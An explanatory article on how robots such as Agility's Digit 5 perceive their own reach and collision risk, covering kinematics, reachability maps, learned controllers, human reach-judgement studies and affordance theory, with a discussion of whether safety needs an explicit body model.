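# How Robots Perceive Reach and Collision Risk, and Whether Safety Needs a Self-Model

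## What a robot has to perceive to avoid causing harm

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a vehicle. It can hurt people directly, by striking them, trapping them or falling on them. To operate safely around people, it must estimate where its body can go, what it is about to touch and how much damage the contact would do. Engineers compute some of these estimates from geometry and train neural networks to produce others, while psychologists and neuroscientists study how animals make theirs. Researchers disagree about whether a machine can make these estimates well without an explicit model of its own body.

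Agility Robotics of Salem, Oregon, unveiled Digit 5, a two-legged humanoid for factories and warehouses, on 15 September 2026. It can reach shelves 7.2 feet (2.2 metres) high (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*) and lift 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms). The robot continuously uses cameras and other sensors to check for people, and when its software detects someone, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the response varies "depending on exactly what sort of human presence is detected" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). The robot also gives visible and audible signals before it moves (Claims Journal, 2026, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*).

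So the robot has to recognise a person and then choose what to do. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a speaker from a humanoid maker describes a robot coming down an aisle towards someone on foot. The robot must first register that a human is ahead, "not a stone pillar", and only then shut down parts of itself. Digit 5 recognises people using an on-board NVIDIA computer called IGX Thor, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. The computer includes what NVIDIA calls a safety island, which has its own power supply and clock and is physically separate from the processors that run the main AI software.

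One of Digit 5's responses is to sit down, presumably because a seated robot has less far to fall. A bolted-down arm that loses power stays roughly where it is, but Digit has to balance actively, so cutting its motors makes it fall, possibly onto someone. An early safety controller from Agility Robotics was outside the robot, and when communication failed, the robot fell. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer inside the body that can intervene when the main control software has a bug or makes a bad decision. The company also added a controlled stop, in which the robot comes to rest before the power goes off.

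Agility's goal is what it calls "cooperative safety", in which the robot works in the same space as people without a barrier but keeps a safe distance from them. Digit 5 ships in 2027. The company cites 65,000 hours of operation, but those hours come from earlier models, which all worked behind barriers at customers' sites, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the new robot will detect people.

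### Reach, contact and self

Suppose Digit 5 is carrying a bin down an aisle when a worker comes round the corner, and a detector marks part of the camera image as a person. A worker in that spot may be in danger or safe, depending on the robot's body and what it is doing, so the detection alone doesn't determine how the robot should respond. The robot must also work out, or its designers must establish in advance, what its body can reach, what will touch what, and which parts of the scene are the robot itself.

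A robot's reach depends on more than arm length. A bin it is carrying sticks out beyond its hands, and a legged robot can also step forward or fall over. An earlier version of the robot Digit was 5 feet 9 inches (1.75 metres) tall, and a falling robot of that height can hit someone nearly that far from its feet. Roboticists use "reachability" to mean whether some part of the robot's body can get to a place, given the body's geometry, its joint limits and the obstacles in between.

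Contact is harder to handle with a simple rule, since a working robot is always touching something. Digit, for example, has to keep its feet pressed on the floor and its hands pressed on the bin. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot safety research lab called Convergent Robotics, contrast this with self-driving cars, where safety centres on not colliding. Most physical tasks require contact with the surroundings, so a robot has to distinguish the contacts its task needs from those that would cause injury. For the latter, it needs to estimate collision risk, meaning both how likely the contact is and how bad it would be. A robot can also cause harm without a collision, and Alt and colleagues give the example of one that hands a knife to a toddler.

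The question of a self-model arises because a robot's cameras usually capture the robot itself. Its forearms, grippers and a carried bin can fill much of the view during a lift. The robot halts unnecessarily if its software treats the forearm as an obstacle, and it fails to avoid a worker's hand beside the gripper if the software treats the hand as part of the robot. NVIDIA describes a related mistake in autonomous forklifts, whose onboard sensors register the walls and cargo inside a lorry trailer as obstacles, causing the forklift to slow to a crawl or stop.

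NVIDIA's remedy for the forklift uses cameras fixed in the building and leaves the truck's own perception unchanged. The cameras track the truck and the workers, and when nobody is in the loading area, a separate safety program temporarily mutes the truck's onboard safety system. The onboard system comes back on if a worker steps in, or if a monitoring program detects that the images no longer resemble those for which the detector is reliable, as when a light is failing or there is steam on a lens. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics to add something similar to Digit 5, including a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot at once. Some of the information a robot needs can therefore come from outside its body, but only where someone has installed the cameras.

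### Joints, sensors and controllers

A robot's body is a chain of rigid parts, called links, connected by joints. Each independent way the body can move is a degree of freedom. An elbow that only bends has one, while a shoulder that swings, lifts and twists has three. Velagapudi writes in Agility Robotics' *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap With NVIDIA Isaac Lab* that an earlier version of the Digit robot had 28. These degrees of freedom affect one another. When the hand grasps a doorknob, the load reaches every joint and changes how the legs must balance.

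Proprioception is the sensing of one's own joint positions, movement and load. In a robot, it comes from position sensors at the joints, measurements of force or motor current, and an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. These sensors measure only the state of the robot's body, so they can't detect a person at a distance.

Forward kinematics turns joint angles into the positions of body parts. For a flat arm with two joints, an upper arm of length L₁ and a forearm of length L₂, the hand is at

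x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

where θ₁ is the shoulder angle and θ₂ the elbow angle. With lengths of 0.40 and 0.30 metres, a shoulder at 30 degrees and an elbow at 60, the hand is 0.35 metres out and 0.50 metres up. A reading that is off by one degree at the shoulder misplaces the hand by about a centimetre. A real arm has more joints and moves in three dimensions, but the calculation proceeds in the same way, link by link. It also offers one route to the question about the self: if the software can compute where the forearm is, and where the camera is, it can predict which part of the image the forearm should occupy and leave that part out when it looks for obstacles. The prediction is only as good as the lengths in it. A bent link spoils it, and so does a bin that nobody entered into the model.

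Inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that put a robot's hand in a desired position. This is routine on a robot with a fixed base, but Agility Robotics explains in *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* that it is harder on a legged robot because the physics changes each time a foot lands or lifts. Designers often assume that both feet stay planted while the hands work. This simplifies the calculation, but it shrinks the space in which the robot can use its hands and keeps it from stepping to catch itself when knocked.

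Instead of calculating each movement, a robot can use a learned controller, also called a policy, which is a trained function that turns observations into motor commands. The two main training methods are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the controller learns to reproduce an expert's demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, as *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) defines it, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties for its actions. For robots, most of the trial and error happens in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Agility Robotics trained a network of fewer than a million parameters (small by current standards) to control Digit's whole body, running decades of simulated time in three or four days. The training program picked random target positions for the hands from the entire space in which Digit should be able to work,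 and rewarded the network for getting the hands close to them. Recordings of human movement would have been easier to obtain, but they include few hand positions near the edges of that space.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Many VLAs output a short sequence of motions at a time, called an action chunk. Alt and colleagues describe π0.5, a VLA that can work in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. It uses a separate component to generate its chunks. In its training mixture, 97.6% of the examples came from sources such as other robots, web images and hand-written labels, so part of its training data comes from bodies unlike the one it controls. Chunks matter for safety because people can move while a chunk runs. If a robot completes a half-second chunk before it uses a new image, a person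 walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres in that time.

### From the fence to the shared aisle

Factories have traditionally avoided most of these difficulties by keeping people out. An industrial arm behind a fence can move fast without perceiving people, and nobody gets hurt as long as nobody is inside. An engineer calculates once, in advance, how far the arm and its load can swing, places the fence beyond that distance, and wires the gate so that opening it stops the machine.

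Earlier Digits worked under the same arrangement. One at a plant of the German parts maker Schaeffler worked behind plexiglass, carrying 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor, and could not detect people nearby. Agility's objection to the barrier is largely commercial. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said in the Claims Journal article that a warehouse cannot take 150 robots if each one needs its own set of plexiglass walls. Alt and colleagues write that existing standards aim to prevent collisions above a critical force, so most tasks that involve contact still require fences or similar equipment. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that research is moving towards robots that perceive and avoid collisions in advance, while standards lag behind the technology. ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial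 robots that must balance actively, is still in preparation, and Agility Robotics is among the contributors.

Removing the safety fence is riskier with a learned controller than with a programmed arm, which repeats a path that an engineer can check beforehand. A learned controller's next movement depends on what its sensors register, so nobody can list all its movements in advance. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, credits the older, non-learning methods with interpretability, predictable behaviour and explicit handling of constraints in well-defined settings, and the learned ones with better adaptation in complex or uncertain settings. An aisle with people in it calls for adaptation because it is uncertain, but it is also where predictable behaviour is most desirable.

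### Can experience replace a model of the body?

People disagree about whether a controller can learn to avoid harm from sensing and experience alone or needs an explicit self-model, a separate representation of the robot's body that software can query and engineers can inspect and update. Agility has built both kinds of controller, and Velagapudi's 2024 comparison of them addresses a similar question, but about keeping a robot upright rather than keeping people safe.

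The model-based controller runs a simplified physical model of Digit on the robot's own computer to calculate where to put a foot. It then uses the masses and inertias of the links to calculate the torque for each joint, and repeats the whole process hundreds or thousands of times a second. The learned controller doesn't use the onboard model. Agility Robotics reports that the learned controller was better at recovering from a lost footing, when the robot may be unable to tell whether something is pushing it or its feet are slipping. It was trained on many kinds of fall and learned responses that work for most of them. This gives some support to relying on experience, since the robot recovered when no accurate model was available.

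But the experience came from a simulator that contained a detailed model of Digit's body, and errors in that model carried over to the controller. Early versions walked well in simulation but slid about on a real floor, because the simulated toes did not strike the ground as the real ones do. Agility's engineers spent six months tracing the causes, which included simplified collision shapes and errors in modeling how energy passes through the actuators. They chose to correct the body model rather than add a penalty for slipping. The learned controller therefore depended on a model of the body during training, but not while walking. Most of the disagreement is about whether a robot also needs the model when it acts.

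The whole-body network raises the same issue. It accepts target positions for the hands and torso, so the planning software above it needs no model of Digit's joints. Since the hands reach their targets, the network's weights must contain information about limb lengths and joint limits, but not as a separate part that anyone can look up or correct. Agility Robotics calls this network an "always on" safety layer. It protects against falling and losing control of the load. Digit 5 detects people with separate hardware.

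Digit 5 can swap its gripper for a paddle, a pincher, a claw or a five-fingered hand, and a new tool can change its reach. In the two-joint arm above, a gripper that is 10 centimetres longer raises L₂ from 0.30 to 0.40 metres. With an explicit model, an engineer changes that one number, and every later calculation of reach and contact uses it. A controller without such a number must have trained with long grippers, or must detect the difference through its sensors as it works, possibly from an unexpectedly early contact, which could injure someone if the contact is with a person. Defenders of the learned approach can answer that a stored length also becomes wrong, without any warning, whenever someone forgets to change it, and that a robot which stops well short of everybody does not need to know its gripper's length to the centimetre. Digit 5, as Agility describes it, keeps that kind of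 distance, but a robot that passes tools to a colleague or helps someone out of bed cannot.

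## Reachability: what the body can get to

To pass a screwdriver to a colleague, a robot has to get its hand to the colleague's hand with the screwdriver's handle facing the colleague. Its elbow must not hit anyone and, if it stands on legs, it must not topple forward. People use "reachable" to mean any one of these conditions or all of them. A robot whose arm is long enough may be unable to turn the handle the right way, and a robot that can do both may still fall over.

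Walter, Külz and colleagues (2026), in *RAM*, give an exact definition for arms on a fixed base. Let M stand for the dimensions of the arm, θ for a full set of joint angles, and f(M, θ) for the pose of the hand that forward kinematics gives for those angles. A pose P is a position together with an orientation, which in three dimensions takes six numbers. Then

Ψ(M, P) = 1 if some θ gives f(M, θ) = P without the arm hitting itself, and 0 otherwise.

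The reachable workspace is the set of all poses for which Ψ is 1. A pose is included if at least one suitable set of joint angles produces it. Most arms can achieve the same hand pose in several postures, and the pose still counts if some of those postures make the arm collide with itself.

The definition covers position, orientation and self-collision. It leaves out obstacles, and the question of balance does not arise for an arm bolted down. It also lets every joint turn through a full circle, whereas real joints usually have stops. An engineer can add the missing conditions as further demands on θ: each angle lies within its stops, no link touches an obstacle, and the centre of mass of a slowly moving robot stays above its feet. Each added demand can only remove poses. Even then a good final posture is not quite enough, since the arm also needs a clear path to it from where it is now.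 (Reachability analysis, despite its name, is a different thing, a method from control theory that computes which states can still avoid a failure.)

A robot can lose its balance during a reach that is well within its arm's range. Suppose a 70-kilogram robot stands with its centre of mass over the middle of its feet and lifts a 20-kilogram bin held 0.6 metres in front of that point. The combined centre of mass moves forward by 20 × 0.6 / 90, or about 0.13 metres. If the robot's toes extend only 0.12 metres forward of the middle of its feet, it tips over unless it leans back or steps.

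### A worked example with two links

Take again the flat arm with an upper arm of 0.40 metres and a forearm of 0.30. The distance r from the shoulder to the hand depends only on the bend of the elbow, θ₂, which is zero when the arm is straight:

r² = L₁² + L₂² + 2 L₁ L₂ cos θ₂

The hand is 0.70 metres from the shoulder when the arm is straight and 0.10 metres away when it is fully folded. As the shoulder turns, the hand can cover the ring between those two distances, but it can't reach points closer to the shoulder.

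For a target 0.65 metres away, the equation gives cos θ₂ = (0.4225 − 0.25) / 0.24, or about 0.72, so the elbow must bend by about 44 degrees. If damage prevents the elbow from straightening beyond a 60-degree bend, the longest reach falls to √0.37, or about 0.61 metres, and the arm can no longer get to the target, although neither link has changed length. A 0.10-metre tool held in line with the forearm raises L₂ to 0.40 metres and the longest reach to about 0.69 metres, so the arm can reach the target again with the elbow bent by about 71 degrees. Software that only added up the lengths would overestimate the damaged arm's reach, giving 0.70 metres without the tool and 0.80 metres with it.

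The same arm shows why orientation and obstacles need separate treatment. The undamaged arm can reach the target in two postures, with the elbow about 13 centimetres to either side of the straight line from shoulder to hand. If a post or a person occupies one side, the arm can still use the other. In both postures the forearm arrives about 25 degrees off that line, so without a wrist the arm cannot do a task that requires it to point straight along the line. At 0.70 metres only one posture remains, and the forearm can point only directly outwards. Arms with more joints have more freedom, but they also lose orientations as they approach full stretch.

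### How robots store what they can reach

Solving for the elbow angle was a simple case of inverse kinematics. Arms with six or seven joints often have no formula for the joint angles, so the software searches for them. It starts from a guess, calculates how far the hand would be from the target and adjusts the angles until the error is small enough. The search is slow, and its success depends on the starting guess. As Walter and colleagues point out, finding a posture proves that the pose is reachable, but the search can fail even when a posture exists.

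A robot that has to check thousands of poses can look up the answers instead of computing each one. A reachability map divides the space around the arm into small cells and marks each one as reachable or not. Walter and colleagues credit the first such map to Zacharias, Borst and Hirzinger in 2007. *RichMap* (2026) explains that a capability map stores a grade for each cell, such as the percentage of hand orientations the arm can achieve there. A mobile robot can also use the data in reverse, to look up where on the floor its base could stand to reach a given object. For this lookup, *Robot Learning of Mobile Manipulation with Reachability Behavior Priors* (2022) computes the arm's workspace in advance, allowing for joint limits and self-collisions.

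The difficulty with maps is their size. A pose has six dimensions, so halving the spacing between cells multiplies their number by roughly 40 to 60. Walter and colleagues compared grids of 12 million, 687 million and 29.6 billion cells. To fill them, a program tried about 50 million random sets of joint angles per second. For each set, it calculated the hand's pose and marked the matching cell unless the arm hit itself. Cells that were never marked counted as unreachable. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of reachable and unreachable poses classified correctly, was 83% on the smallest grid and 87% on both larger ones. The finest grid was no more accurate than the middle one because, for some arms, the program reached its ten-minute limit before marking every reachable cell. *RM4D* (2024) reduces the size by using a map with only four dimensions for common six- and seven-axis arms.

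Any such map is valid for only one arm and must be recomputed if the gripper changes. To avoid this, Walter and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 billion labelled poses from 30,000 arm designs. The network takes an arm's dimensions and a pose, and outputs the probability that the arm can reach that pose. On designs absent from its training, it had a balanced accuracy of 84% and took 147 nanoseconds per query. An earlier learned method that also works across designs had 69% and took 22 milliseconds. Of the 16 points the network lost, 13 came from errors in the training labels, two from having to cover many designs and only one from replacing the map with a network. The network still needs an explicit description of the body.

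### How well people judge their own reach

People make a similar judgement when they decide whether to stretch for a cup or get up. *Spatial context and visual perception for action* (Coello, 2005) describes the classic test. A person sits facing a table, usually with the trunk restrained, and says, without reaching, whether an object is close enough to touch. The experimenter varies the object's distance in steps and notes where the answer changes. People scale the limit to their own arm, but they overestimate their reach by about 10% of an arm's length.

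The size of the error varies a lot with the test. *Reachability and the sense of embodiment in amputees using prostheses* measured how far each participant could reach, then projected targets at 25 distances around that limit, 8 millimetres apart, five times each in random order. Healthy participants could reach 70.0 centimetres on average and judged that they could reach 72.5, an overestimate of less than 4%, while amputees overestimated by more.

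Poor visual conditions account for some of this. Coello and a colleague showed eight people targets within 5 centimetres of their maximum reach. The judged limit was 1 millimetre short of the real one against a background of random dots, but 15 millimetres beyond it against a dark background, because objects in an empty dark scene look closer than they are.

Another explanation is habit, since people normally lean forward when they reach and may be unable to discount the trunk when an experimenter holds it still. Coello, Bartolo and colleagues (2008), in *Perceiving What Is Reachable Depends on Motor Representations*, note that the overestimate shrinks when the torso is free to move, as this account predicts, but does not disappear. Fischer (2000), in *Estimating reachability*, had ten people judge their reach both standing and lying on their backs, where they could neither lean nor fall.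 The error shrank for objects at their side but grew for objects above the head, and habit does not explain that increase. Fischer doubted that any single cause explained the results.

Asking people to judge their reach may itself add error. Heft (1993), in *A Methodological Note on Overestimates of Reaching Distance*, found that people overestimated their reach when they had to concentrate on judging it, and judged better when reaching was part of another task. In *Can I reach that?*, participants looked at a target, closed their eyes and then touched the remembered spot, or pointed towards it if they thought it was too far. The bias fell to about 2%, and participants improved over the trials even though they could neither see nor feel whether they had been right. Similarly, a robot may be less accurate when engineers ask it whether it can reach a target than when they let it move.

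It is unclear whether people judge reach by comparing the distance with a stored arm length, as a robot with an explicit model could. *Diagnostics and Training of Affordance Perception in Healthy Young Adults* found that participants overestimated the length of their arms by 4.8 centimetres on average, with individual errors ranging from 7.8 centimetres too short to 22 too long. These errors did not correlate with how accurately the same people judged reach. This is some evidence against a stored length that people can consult and report, but not against one they use without being able to report it. Coello and colleagues found signs that the motor system takes part. They applied magnetic pulses to the brains of seven people as they judged reach. The pulses sped up responses wherever they were applied, but by 34 milliseconds less over the motor cortex, especially for targets near the limit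 of reach.

Evidence from three people without proprioception is mixed, so it is hard to say how much judging reach depends on feeling one's own arm. Coello tested G.L., who had lost all sense of touch and movement below the nose but had normal vision. She overestimated her reach by 73 millimetres against the dotted background and by 108 in the dark, far more than the others did. But *Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception* reports on two people with similar losses whose errors resembled the averages of groups of students and older adults.

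People do adjust their estimates when their reach changes. In an experiment similar to the stiff-elbow example above, Lin, Plack and Linkenauger (2021), in *The Influence of Perceptual-Motor Variability on the Perception of Action Boundaries*, fitted 16 people with a motorised elbow brace. After 36 practice reaches with a free elbow, participants judged that they could reach 51.9 centimetres. After practice with the brace stopping the elbow from straightening beyond 60 degrees, they estimated 44.4 centimetres. When the limit changed at random between practice reaches, they estimated 48.9 centimetres. Participants could not see their arms while judging, so they had learned the new limit from practice. But Lin and colleagues did not report how far participants could reach in the brace, so the 7.5-centimetre drop in their estimates may have been too small or too large.

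False visual information also changes how far people think they can reach. In *Judgments of reachability are independent of visuomotor adaptation*, de Grave, Brenner and Smeets (2011) showed six people a virtual image of a cube they were holding, shifted by 5 centimetres. When the image was farther away than the real cube, they overestimated their reach by 7.1 centimetres, and when it was closer, by 2.3. The change did not correspond to how much each person's hand movements had adapted to the shift, and in a second session some participants' judgements moved the opposite way. People can evidently correct their hand movements without correcting their estimates of reach to match.

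Balance also affects how people judge their reach. Robinovitch (1998), in *Perception of postural limits during reaching*, asked 51 people to predict how far they could reach and then had them try. They overestimated their reach when standing upright and underestimated it when bending forward. Robinovitch suggests that people lower their estimates when an action seems risky, which would be a sensible bias if an error could make them fall.

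Finally, an object within reach may not stay there long enough to be touched. Tani, Okuuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction time-related compression underlies overestimation of time-constrained reachability*, showed 14 people a target for 0.1 to 1 second and asked whether they could have touched it in that time. For near targets, participants judged 0.32 seconds to be enough, but they needed 0.63 when they actually reached. In a second experiment with 26 people, most of the error came from reaction time. Participants allowed about 0.08 seconds for reacting but took 0.39, while they underestimated movement time only slightly. The experiments did not involve pulling a hand away from a machine, but if the same error occurs there, workers will tend to think they can get clear of a moving arm when they can't, and a robot should not rely on them to do so.

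### Reaching and striking

A robot can hit anything it can reach. In *Learning to Reach by Building a Representation of Peri-Personal Space* (the space near the body), Juett and Kuipers used one record of an arm's movements both to hit objects and to avoid them. Their Baxter robot took up 1,001 random postures over about ten hours and stored the joint angles and the views from three fixed cameras for each. It linked neighbouring postures by 6,460 moves and stored, for each move, the part of each image that the gripper would sweep through. The robot hits an object by picking a move whose swept area overlaps the object in all three views, and it avoids an object by ruling out such moves. Reaches planned this way bumped the target in 90% of trials.

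Baxter did this without a three-dimensional model of its arm. While collecting the postures, however, it used a motion planner with geometric models of itself and its surroundings to reject dangerous postures, because it had no touch sensors and could have damaged itself. Like Digit's learned walking controller, it needed the explicit model only during learning.

A map of where the hand can go leaves out places where the robot can hurt people. In the two-link example, the hand cannot get within 0.10 metres of the shoulder, but the upper arm passes through that space on every swing. The elbow can strike someone standing well to the side of the hand's path. The hand's orientation matters for the task but hardly at all for a collision, so the hand may be able to break someone's wrist in a place where it cannot turn a screw.

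The two uses also differ in which error is worse. If a planner wrongly classes a shelf as within reach, the robot stretches and fails, or overbalances. If it wrongly classes a worker as out of reach, the robot may hit the worker. Walter and colleagues' network errs mostly by classing unreachable poses as reachable, especially near the edge of the workspace. Such errors spoil plans, and when Walter and colleagues used the network to adjust paths, it moved some points towards places the arm could not reach. For marking where people should not stand, the same errors are mostly harmless. The danger to people comes from using the network on arms unlike those in its training. It classed most poses as unreachable for arms with one or two joints, and it missed more and more reachable poses as the number of joints rose to eight and nine. Walter and colleagues call the failure on the simplest arms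 graceful because it limits false reports of reach, but missing a reachable pose is the worse error for a person standing next to the arm.

A designer can keep two reach figures for the same arm. With the damaged elbow and the 0.10-metre tool, a task planner should assume a reach of no more than 0.69 metres, but people should stay more than 0.80 metres from the shoulder in case the elbow comes free.

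## Affordances: what the surroundings allow a given body to do

An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible for a particular body, such as gripping the lip of a shelf or resting a bin on it. A robot may be able to reach a shelf but not use it, because the lip is too thick for its gripper or the board would bend under a full bin. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun and set out the idea in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book. He defined affordances as what the environment "offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", for good or ill.

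Gibson's first example is the ground, which an animal can stand on if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but how large and rigid the surface must be depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. If a surface that supports a person is also at knee height, the person can sit on it, so the right height differs for a child and an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, because the hand has to span the distance between opposite faces.

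On Gibson's account, an affordance does not change with what someone wants. A postbox lets people post letters even when they have none to post. Affordances can also be harmful. A person can walk along the edge of a cliff or fall off it, and a knife can be used for cutting but can also injure its holder. Gibson called the harmful ones negative affordances and insisted that they are facts about a thing and an animal, regardless of what the animal feels.

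The most disputed part of the theory is its claim that animals perceive affordances directly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an ant and a drop of honey. The usual account is that the ant has to identify the honey, remember that honey contains sugar and infer that it can eat it. Gibson's account is that the ant perceives something edible and eats it. If Gibson is right, an animal may be able to perceive danger without using a description of its own body.

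### A property of the world or a relation to it

Gibson wrote that an affordance "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer", which leaves open where an affordance is located. Ecological psychologists, who work in Gibson's tradition, still argue about this, as the blog post *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026) acknowledges.

Michael Turvey and colleagues proposed in 1981 that affordances are dispositions of things in the environment. A disposition is a property that shows only under the right conditions, as fragility does when something strikes a pane of glass. Each affordance has a matching ability in the animal, called an effectivity. A tree is climbable, a squirrel can climb, and climbing happens when the two meet. *Understanding affordances* (Dotov, Nie and de Wit, 2012) gives Turvey's later notation, W = j(X, Z), where X is a thing with the relevant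 property, Z is an animal with the matching ability, and j combines them into a system W in which the action occurs. An advantage of this definition is that the tree stays climbable when no squirrel is nearby.

Thomas Stoffregen objected in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003) that Turvey's definition may create a problem for direct perception. Presumably, an animal that perceived only the tree's half would still have to combine it with its own half, which looks like inference. Stoffregen therefore defined affordances as properties of the animal and environment together. Anthony Chemero, also in 2003, defined them as relations between an animal's abilities and features of its surroundings. A stair's climbability, for example, is a relation between the height of the step and the climber's ability. The encyclopedia still calls Turvey's version the standard one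 and the basis of most experiments.

An engineer who labels part of a shared warehouse map "climbable" faces the same problem. The label is correct only for some robots, so the map must also store which abilities it assumes. All three definitions require information about both the place and the body, but they differ on whether the place's contribution can be meaningfully described separately.

Dotov and colleagues would deny that most robots perceive affordances. Software can estimate the length of a gap and compare it with a stored maximum step, but this is ordinary inference, and they argue that calling it affordance perception turns the term into a buzzword. Roboticists still use the term for any estimate of what a body can do with a thing. This looser usage is harmless as long as nobody takes it as evidence that a robot works without a body model.

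### Stairs and doorways

William Warren made the idea measurable in *Perceiving affordances* (1984) by showing people stairs of different heights and asking which ones they could climb. Tall people accepted higher steps than short people did, but both groups changed their answer at the same ratio of step height to leg length. The University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Climbability* gives this ratio as 88%, with leg length calculated as standing height minus sitting height. The limit is therefore 0.66 metres for someone with 0.75-metre legs and 0.79 metres for someone with 0.90-metre legs, so only the second person can climb a 0.70-metre step.

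Such a number is called a body-scaled ratio. It has no units because it divides one length by another. Warren could predict the limit from a model of how legs bend and push, and the step height people preferred from the energy they used in climbing. The judgements therefore matched what bodies can do. Leg length alone was not enough to predict the limit for older adults, whose legs are weaker, so researchers had to add other physical measurements.

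Warren and Suzanne Whang did the same for doorways in 1987. Both broad and narrow walkers began to turn their shoulders when an opening was less than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. Someone with 45-centimetre shoulders would start turning at about 58 centimetres, which leaves roughly 7 centimetres on each side for swaying and steering errors.

Ratios from different experiments are hard to compare. Franchak and Adolph (2014) point out that some researchers report the smallest doorway that anyone got through and others the highest step anyone managed, while others estimate a threshold. In their own work on squeezing sideways through doorways, Franchak and Adolph fit a curve to each person's rate of success. The chance of getting through a doorway of width w is

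P(success | w) = Φ((w − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, μ is the width at which half the attempts succeed, and σ measures how gradual the change is. With typical values from one experiment, 26.7 centimetres for μ and 0.5 for σ, a doorway one centimetre wider than the threshold works about 98% of the time and one a centimetre narrower about 2%. The threshold itself is a reasonable summary of a person's ability. It would be a terrible setting for a robot, which would hit the door frame on every second attempt.

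### Reading width from eye height

How could anyone see a ratio without first measuring the doorway? The ecological answer uses the height of the eyes above the floor. Suppose a person with eye height E stands at a distance d from a doorway of width W. The foot of the doorway appears at an angle α below the horizon, and the opening spans an angle φ from side to side. Then

E = d tan α and W = 2d tan(φ/2)

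so that

W / E = 2 tan(φ/2) / tan α

The distance cancels out and both remaining angles are available in the light reaching the eye, so the doorway's width in units of eye height is too. Warren and Whang tested whether people use this information by changing the layout of a room so that eye height gave one answer and ordinary cues to size and distance gave another. Participants' judgements followed eye height.

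This is a real argument against needing a model of the scene in metres, but a weaker one against needing information about the body. The walker needs to know the doorway's width relative to their shoulders, and the equation gives its width relative to their eye height. Someone with an eye height of 1.60 metres and 45-centimetre shoulders should start turning when the doorway is 58.5 centimetres wide, which is 0.366 of eye height. A nervous system or a small neural network could follow the rule of walking straight through whenever W/E is above 0.366 without representing a single length. But the value 0.366 depends on this person's body and can't be obtained from the view of the doorway.

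If the same person puts on shoes with 10-centimetre soles, eye height rises to 1.70 metres but shoulder width stays the same. The old rule now gives a minimum doorway width of 62 centimetres, so the person turns sideways for openings that are wide enough to walk straight through. A robot has the same problem when a technician moves its camera up the mast. The problem is worse when the robot picks up a bin wider than its shoulders. The camera height does not change, so the old rule gives the same minimum width and the robot drives the bin into the door frame.

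The optical pattern can also mislead. Gibson describes an adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it because the light specified air. Vision is also a poor guide to friction. Franchak and Adolph (2013), in *Gut estimates*, cite findings that shine is an unreliable sign of a slippery floor and that people judged a slippery slope accurately only after rubbing their feet on it.

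### When the body changes

Experimenters have changed people's height or way of moving to find out what they need to adjust their judgments of what they can do. Leonard Mark and colleagues put people in platform shoes and asked them to judge which surfaces they could sit on or climb. People who stood still with their backs against a wall could not adjust to their new height. Those allowed to stand naturally did adjust, even without practising sitting or climbing, and practice brought no further improvement. The slight sway of a standing body was apparently enough, since it shifts the view in a way that depends on eye height. Similarly, another group found that people new to wheelchairs accurately judged which barriers they could roll under only if they could move their heads.

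Ecological psychologists think this supports their position. Gibson had already written that "to perceive the world is to co-perceive oneself", meaning that the light that carries information about the surroundings also carries information about the observer's body. On this view, a person in new shoes sees their new height by moving, without looking up a stored height and correcting it.

Girth is harder to judge. Franchak and Adolph followed 11 pregnant women, most of them monthly, and had them squeeze sideways through an adjustable doorway. The narrowest doorway they could fit through widened by 0.39 centimetres a week. Their decisions about which doorways to try changed accordingly, with an average error of 1.6 centimetres, the same as that of non-pregnant adults in an earlier experiment. They had evidently learned enough from everyday life to judge which doorways they could fit through.

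Franchak and Adolph then tested a faster change in body size by strapping a foam belly, 15 centimetres deep and stuffed with dry beans, to 12 students and asking which doorways they could squeeze through. The students could move freely behind the starting line, so they could sway as much as people need to when adjusting to platform shoes. On average they said they needed 38.2 centimetres but actually needed 27.9, and every student overestimated. After 20 attempts, the average judgement fell to 28.3 centimetres, and the typical error fell from 10.25 centimetres to 2.4.

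Most of the mistake seems to have come from the foam belly compressing against the door frame. With the belly uncompressed, the students measured about 35.6 centimetres from back to belly, only 2.6 less than their first estimate. They judged their new size fairly well, but not how far the belly would compress, which nobody can see from the starting line. Franchak and Adolph conclude that sway is enough for people to adjust to changes in height, but that adjusting to changes that involve compression requires practising the action itself. Practice doesn't always work quickly. In an earlier study they cite, people new to wheelchairs still misjudged doorways after eight days.

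These results rule out the strongest version of the claim, that a perceiver can perceive an affordance from light alone. The students stood at the same line and looked at the same kind of doorway before and after the 20 attempts, yet their answers changed by 10 centimetres. They were no longer getting what they had learned about the belly through their eyes, so they must have retained it.

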